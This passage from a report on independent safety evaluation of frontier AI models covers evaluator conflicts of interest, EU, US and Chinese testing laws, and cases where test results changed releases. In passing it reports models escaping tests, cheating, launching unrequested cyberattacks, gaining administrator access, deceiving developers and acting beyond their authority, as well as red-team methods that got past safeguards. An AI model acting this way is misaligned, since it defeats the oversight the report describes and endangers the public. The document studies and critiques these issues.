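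None of OpenAI's four November assessments appears to have produced a public report by early December 2026. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027, and it plans a more complete assessment with broader access early that year. Apollo gave no start date, but even if its four months began on the day of the announcement, they would end in mid-March. METR's work at Anthropic under the new terms doesn't appear to have led to a published report either, although METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got this access. The public results so far come from smaller exercises, including SecureBio's pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and the summary that METR and Redwood published in October.

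## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it tests?

An evaluator with good access may still go easy on a developer if it needs the developer's money or goodwill. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 differ greatly in how much of this pressure remains, but none removes it completely, because in each case the developer chose who would examine it.

### How a developer can influence its evaluator

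Payment is the most obvious influence on an evaluator, and the next contract often matters more than the current one. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million per assessment and expects a 90% chance of another contract after a favourable report, but a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then lowers its expected income from the next contract by $800,000 (40% of $2 million), even if its current fee doesn't depend on its findings.

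A developer that chooses its evaluator can influence the results without pressuring anyone. It can pick an organisation known for mild reports, or one whose methods are unlikely to find a particular problem. Approving individual staff gives it another way to influence the results. Transluce says that OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but a company could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic.

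Unpaid evaluators, like paid ones, depend on being invited back, because they need access to unreleased models to do their research and probably to attract donations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power", which he thinks is why evaluators accept rushed deadlines.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can threaten its independence more than the evaluation fee does. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Individual assessors may also have conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a developer they used to work for or hoping to work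 for the company they are assessing.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on audit design comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 for a new system with four changes:

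- Chance decided which auditor went to which factory.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. They recorded 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

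The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move an average factory to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties, made most of the cuts.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses them, pays them and checks their work. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and checks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An AI company that adopted only central payment couldn't count on the same result.

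Evaluating AI also differs from auditing factories in important ways. Gujarat's regulator could require an audit and shut down a factory, which gave the owner a reason to act on an honest report. AI evaluators usually have no regulator with such powers behind them. A second inspector could also measure the same chimney and show that the first had lied. A second AI evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the automated cyber tests, but checking a judgement about whether a model is hiding its intentions would be much harder.

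Finally, Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do this. They might be more likely to soften a conclusion or leave out an awkward question, which is harder to detect.

### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming and tests of Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's minimum would average $200 million a year, almost 15 times METR's total contributions in 2024. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work, though it thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

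Accenture already had a large stake in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. The partners have since launched a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for companies to use, the finding would damage a product that the rest of Accenture sells. NPR found that the two companies' press releases on the evaluation did not address this conflict.

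On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. The signatories think embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture clearly fails. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they also think AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, or tie any payment or reward to its findings.

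The case for using Accenture anyway is that it can supply more people than the small non-profits can and knows how businesses use AI. It also depends less on Anthropic than a small firm would, because it has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, described in Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But the two partnerships give Accenture a commercial interest in the reputation of both companies' products. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's agreement with Anthropic allows it to evaluate other developers, so the same conflict could arise if it evaluated OpenAI.

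Faculty's tests could still make Claude safer, because Anthropic can fix the problems they reveal. They are weaker evidence for a public claim that Claude is safe. To strengthen that claim, Accenture could keep Faculty's pay and promotions separate from sales of Claude, and Anthropic could ask an unconnected evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests.

A company can also want to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four November partners, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but another small firm might avoid upsetting a potential buyer.

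### Donations and free computing time

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot, which removes one reason to please the company. But the two organisations have not settled the details of the larger assessment planned for early 2027, so Transluce could lose that work if the relationship worsens.

METR relies on donors. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, or for a review of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide. With this much donor money, METR could lose any one developer's goodwill and still fund its work. Its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and on the Hugging Face attack also suggest that it is willing to publish embarrassing findings.

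Donor funding doesn't guarantee independence, however. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI developers. A donor who worries about AI might also be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one, so an evaluator should disclose its main donors as well as any payments from developers.

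Free computing time is harder to refuse, because an outsider usually can't run an unreleased model without the developer's computers. It seems acceptable for a developer to pay for computing that the test itself requires, as OpenAI will for Transluce's pilot. Free credits for an evaluator's other research are more of a problem, because the developer could withdraw them after a critical report. METR's free use of companies' products carries this risk. Evaluators could reduce the pressure by paying for the computing they use outside an assessment, or by asking for credits that the developer can't cancel early.

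### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also influence an evaluation through its own staff, because an evaluator learns less if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on investigating the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a significant breach of trust and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

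The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

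The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published what information the three mishandled, and it may have legal or security reasons for that. The two accounts may also overlap, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know.

The dismissals can discourage other staff even if OpenAI was justified. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. On 8 October, the three sent OpenAI's leadership a letter asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its staff. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

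Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. But OpenAI restricts which employees Apollo's team can speak to freely, which makes the worry about staff more serious.

Employees may have little legal protection if they speak up. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated (reported in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024). A developer could help by giving staff written rules on what they can tell an evaluator. It could also have its board, instead of the managers under assessment, review any plan to punish someone for talking to an evaluator.

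### Comparing the remedies

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Other remedies would change who pays evaluators, who chooses them or who they can work for.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Hidden conflicts and payment by results | The developer's choice of evaluator | Little money, but a developer may refuse the terms |
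| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a quick move to a developer | Pressure on the evaluator's organisation | Fewer recruits |
| Pooled or public funding | Dependence on one developer's fees | Choice of evaluator, unless the pool makes it | A levy or taxes, and staff to run the fund |
| Random assignment | Choice of a lenient evaluator and fear of losing repeat work | Limits on access | Several qualified evaluators and less continuity |
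| Accreditation | Unqualified evaluators | Competition to please developers | Delay, and barriers for small groups |

AEF-1 is the easiest to adopt. SecureBio, which helped to write it, discloses any funding for an assessment and never accepts money that depends on the results. It also states which versions of a model it tested and whether its access was good enough. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with the model, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure let readers see that the assessment was rushed, but it did not give SecureBio more time.

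Financial auditing already uses cooling-off periods. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief had worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. AI evaluators could face a similar wait before joining a developer they had assessed. Making a developer's employees wait before becoming evaluators would do more harm. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. It may be better to keep former employees off assessments of their old company, and require them to disclose any shares they still hold, than to exclude them from the field.

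Pooled funding has a precedent in Germany. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that now certifies cars and medical devices. Because the association also insured the boilers, it presumably had a financial reason to find faults. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but they would have to give up control of it. Otherwise, the largest contributors could favour lenient evaluators. Public funding would avoid that problem, but evaluators could then come under political pressure, as federally funded research centres might.

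Random assignment deals most directly with the $800,000 penalty in the earlier example. If a fund drew the next evaluator by lot, a critical report would not reduce anyone's chance of being chosen. But a newcomer drawn to test OpenAI would lack the knowledge METR has gained from working there repeatedly. The draw also needs enough candidates. If five organisations could study whether a model deceives its developers and two had ties to the company, three would remain in the draw. Some specialisms may have only one qualified organisation, so a draw would make no difference there.

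Accreditation would help a fund decide which evaluators to include in the draw. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accreditation, along with a broker to connect evaluators with AI companies. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom proposes government licences for evaluators, argues that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business. A licence alone might not prevent this, since Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm and still had reasons to please Enron.

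A shortage of qualified people limits all of these remedies. Freedman estimates that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that METR's six researchers at Anthropic are too few to audit a company of that size. Most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the developers, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out, so an evaluator that grows quickly will probably have to recruit from them.

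Developers can give up some control before this shortage ends. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay into a common fund and let its managers choose evaluators from those that meet AEF-1. If several were qualified, the managers could draw lots, and they could pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. Either company could still leave the fund after a report it disliked, but only publicly.

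## What testing does the law require?

European Union law requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for serious risks. China requires companies to test chatbots and similar services before launch, mainly for what the services write. California requires developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments. New York will do much the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028. The federal government has no equivalent rule, since Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord leave testing voluntary.

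### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning versatile models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The American state laws start at 10^26, ten times as many, so a developer may have to test a model under the EU's rules that California's law does not cover.

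Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that the European Commission expects developers to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

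The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Under the Code, a developer runs light tests at set points during development and a fuller evaluation before release. It then decides whether each risk is acceptable, using measurable levels of risk that it must define in advance. At least one of these must be a level the model has not reached, and the developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its evidence. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. These rules combine a threshold with something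 like a safety case, but the developer still chooses how much risk to accept.

Article 55 of the Act requires an evaluation but doesn't say who must do it. The Code requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, found nobody qualified, and treats the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. Developers might use the second exception often because qualified evaluators are scarce. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described a slightly stricter rule in November 2026, saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

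The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI may have had other outside tests that it counts towards complying with the Code.

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which contains the test results, the outside evaluators' reports and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the public may see only a summary. It is due by the time of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish, so the full report could arrive as late as three weeks after release.

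A developer must update the report when it has reason to think that its argument no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or caused a serious incident. If the developer is making the change itself, it must update the report first. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. These triggers resemble those Britain's AI Security Institute proposed, with a regular deadline added to cover changes that nobody notices.

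### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, and to evaluate a model itself if the documents are inadequate or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever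 is higher.

The British institute has no such powers. If the US government asked an American company to keep a model from the Commission, the company would have to weigh that request against a large fine. It could avoid the conflict by not offering the model in Europe.

The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

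On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

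The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). As of early December, it does not appear to have announced an evaluation of its own, a restriction or a fine under these rules.

The Act may not cover every dangerous model. It generally excludes research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. A lawyer could therefore argue that the duty to evaluate did not apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could answer that the Code covers risks during development, but that argument is easier to make about a model being prepared for release.

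### California and New York require publication

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three American state laws share a template. Their main duties apply to developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

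California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how they set thresholds, assess models against them, use outside assessors and review the results before deciding on a release. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders took part. It can publish this information in a system card.

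SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for testing. A developer's published framework could promise a demanding series of cyberattack simulations or a short written analysis, and either might satisfy the law. But the developer has to do what the framework promises. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or making a misleading statement about following it. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework risked mainly embarrassment. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

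California's law covers internal deployment more clearly than the EU's does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The public can't see them, and the law doesn't let the office stop the internal use or delay a release.

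SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who told METR about the same danger would have to rely on some other protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on developers, who must publish a framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents and register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither state requires an independent audit of a developer's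 compliance.

New York amended its law after passing it, so summaries of it can be out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists the New York law's thresholds as 100 casualties and at least $100 million in computing costs. These figures probably come from the earlier version, because Davis Wright Tremaine finds that Illinois closely follows the thresholds in both California's law and the amended New York law.

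### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, including the rule that it follow its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read these on the premises and take no copies.

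The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a company commits in its framework to run a simulated cyberattack ten times before each release. The auditor can confirm that the company did the ten runs and reported them honestly, but doesn't have to ask whether ten runs were enough or whether a better harness would have changed the result.

The independence rules address some of evaluators' conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide, for example, whether Accenture's business selling Claude disqualifies it from auditing Anthropic.

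The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. A developer that misses an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

SB 315 includes a registration rule, which is its closest equivalent to a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but contains no test results.

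### California's rules for outside assessors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI assessors. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), sets up a system of independent verification organisations. These are outside bodies that the state approves to assess the safety of AI models and their safeguards (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity (CIO Dive).

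Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 appears to require developers to commission an assessment. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "framework" for assessments and mentions no duty to have one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an early analysis of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

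The two laws could still be useful. An approved list would help a developer, or a fund like the one that some evaluators want, to find qualified assessors. If California later required audits, it would already have rules for the auditors.

### China tests content before launch

In China, a company needs the authorities' acceptance before it launches a public generative AI service. Since August 2023, national rules have required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any such service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

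The company tests the service itself or hires an assessor, then sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there try out the service before the national regulator accepts the filing. The process is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch a covered service without it.

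The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out three groups of questions:

| Questions | Minimum number prepared | Minimum number sampled | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

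A service can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Because of the third group of questions, a company can't pass by making its service refuse everything. That group includes questions about China's political system and history, so the service can't avoid those subjects altogether.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine. Some of these risks, such as promoting terrorism in the first group, are also ones that Western developers test for. But the question sets don't measure whether a model can break into a company network or guide a novice through making a virus. A 2024 technical document that preceded the standard told developers to watch for models that deceive people,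 copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it set no test or pass rate for these abilities.

A model could therefore pass easily and still be dangerous. For example, a set of questions about content would probably miss the weakness that the British and American institutes found in Kimi K3's safeguards against cyberattacks. The filing rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

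### The regimes compared

| Law | Main requirement | Who tests | When | Who sees the results | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A test | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Before release, with later updates | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
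| California SB 53 | Publication, and following one's own framework | The developer, as its framework provides | Summary due by release | The public gets a summary; the state gets summaries on internal use | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for assessors | Approved outside organisations | Apparently when a developer asks | Unclear | Apparently not |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication | The developer | From January 2027, summary due by release | The public gets a summary | No approval step |
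| Illinois SB 315 | Publication, plus an audit of compliance | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | Summary due by release; yearly audit from 2028 | The public gets a summary and a redacted audit report | Only registration, with no review of safety |
| China's filing rules | A test of content | The developer or a hired assessor, then officials | Before public launch | The regulator | Yes |

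Larch, the invented model used earlier to compare developers' rules, shows how these differences could affect a release. It was good at simulated attacks on company networks and launched 4 attacks that nobody had requested. Its safeguards stopped 92% of attempts at misuse, but its developer had promised not to release it below 95%.

In Europe, a developer that had signed the Code would have to explain in its Model Report why 92% was good enough and why the 4 unrequested attacks were an acceptable risk. It would normally need an outside evaluator's results as well. It would not need official approval before the release, but the Commission could object afterwards.

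In California, releasing Larch at 92% would break the developer's published promise and could cost it $1 million. The developer could avoid the penalty by first lowering its requirement to 90%, then publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days. In Illinois, an auditor might criticise how the developer applied its rule, though perhaps only months after the release. Chinese officials could block Larch if it gave too many unacceptable answers about politics, but its record of attacking networks would not affect its score on the standard's questions.

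### Enforcement in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive.

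IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims: that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026 and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. It also states that OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of those cases are confirmed cyberattacks.

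OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court had ruled on the allegations as of the November reports.

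The state did not bring either claim directly under SB 53, perhaps because the attack poorly fits that law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law may therefore barely apply to serious warning signs.

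Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count them differently and reach a much larger sum. A court order could change testing more than these payments would, since it would force OpenAI to put in place monitoring systems and secure test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports.

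On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

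These demands are part of an investigation and don't show that either company broke the law. The FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It could act against a developer that exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested a model, but it would have a weaker case against one that openly said it had done little testing.

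## When have test results changed a release?

Since May 2025, test results have led AI developers to add safeguards to several models, restrict access to two and cancel one. Most of these models still went on sale. The table lists the best-documented cases, including a suspension that followed a government order and a release that went ahead after a worrying result.

| Date | Model | Who ran the test | What it found | What happened next |
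|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | The model might significantly help people with basic training to make weapons | Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, SecureBio and invited experts | Small gains in biology over models that were already close to the High threshold | OpenAI released it with the safeguards for a High model |
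| May to August 2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards | OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released both |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software by itself | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | One method got past all the cyber safeguards | OpenAI updated the safeguards |
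| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers, after release | A way past some cyber safeguards | The US government restricted access, and Anthropic suspended the model and added a filter |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and outside experts | Cyber abilities at the Critical level | OpenAI delayed the release and limited the most advanced cyber features |
| Before September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Simulated attacks that nobody had requested, in 29.2% of runs | OpenAI released it on 3 September |
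| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | More deception than its predecessor, and actions beyond its authority | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### Precautionary safeguards in 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests, it did clearly better than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for these safeguards, although the tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for them. The company added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Because the model's files are so large, a thief would need a long time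 to copy them under this limit, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

Anthropic called the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 a precaution, though it may have had little choice. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required stricter safeguards unless it had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. An inconclusive result therefore counted against releasing Opus 4 with the old safeguards.

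OpenAI faced a similar question two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. It corrected laboratory protocols better than any earlier OpenAI model, but worse than the median expert with a PhD. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap overstates the agent's general lead over o3.

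Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought that it could save trained researchers days of reading, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

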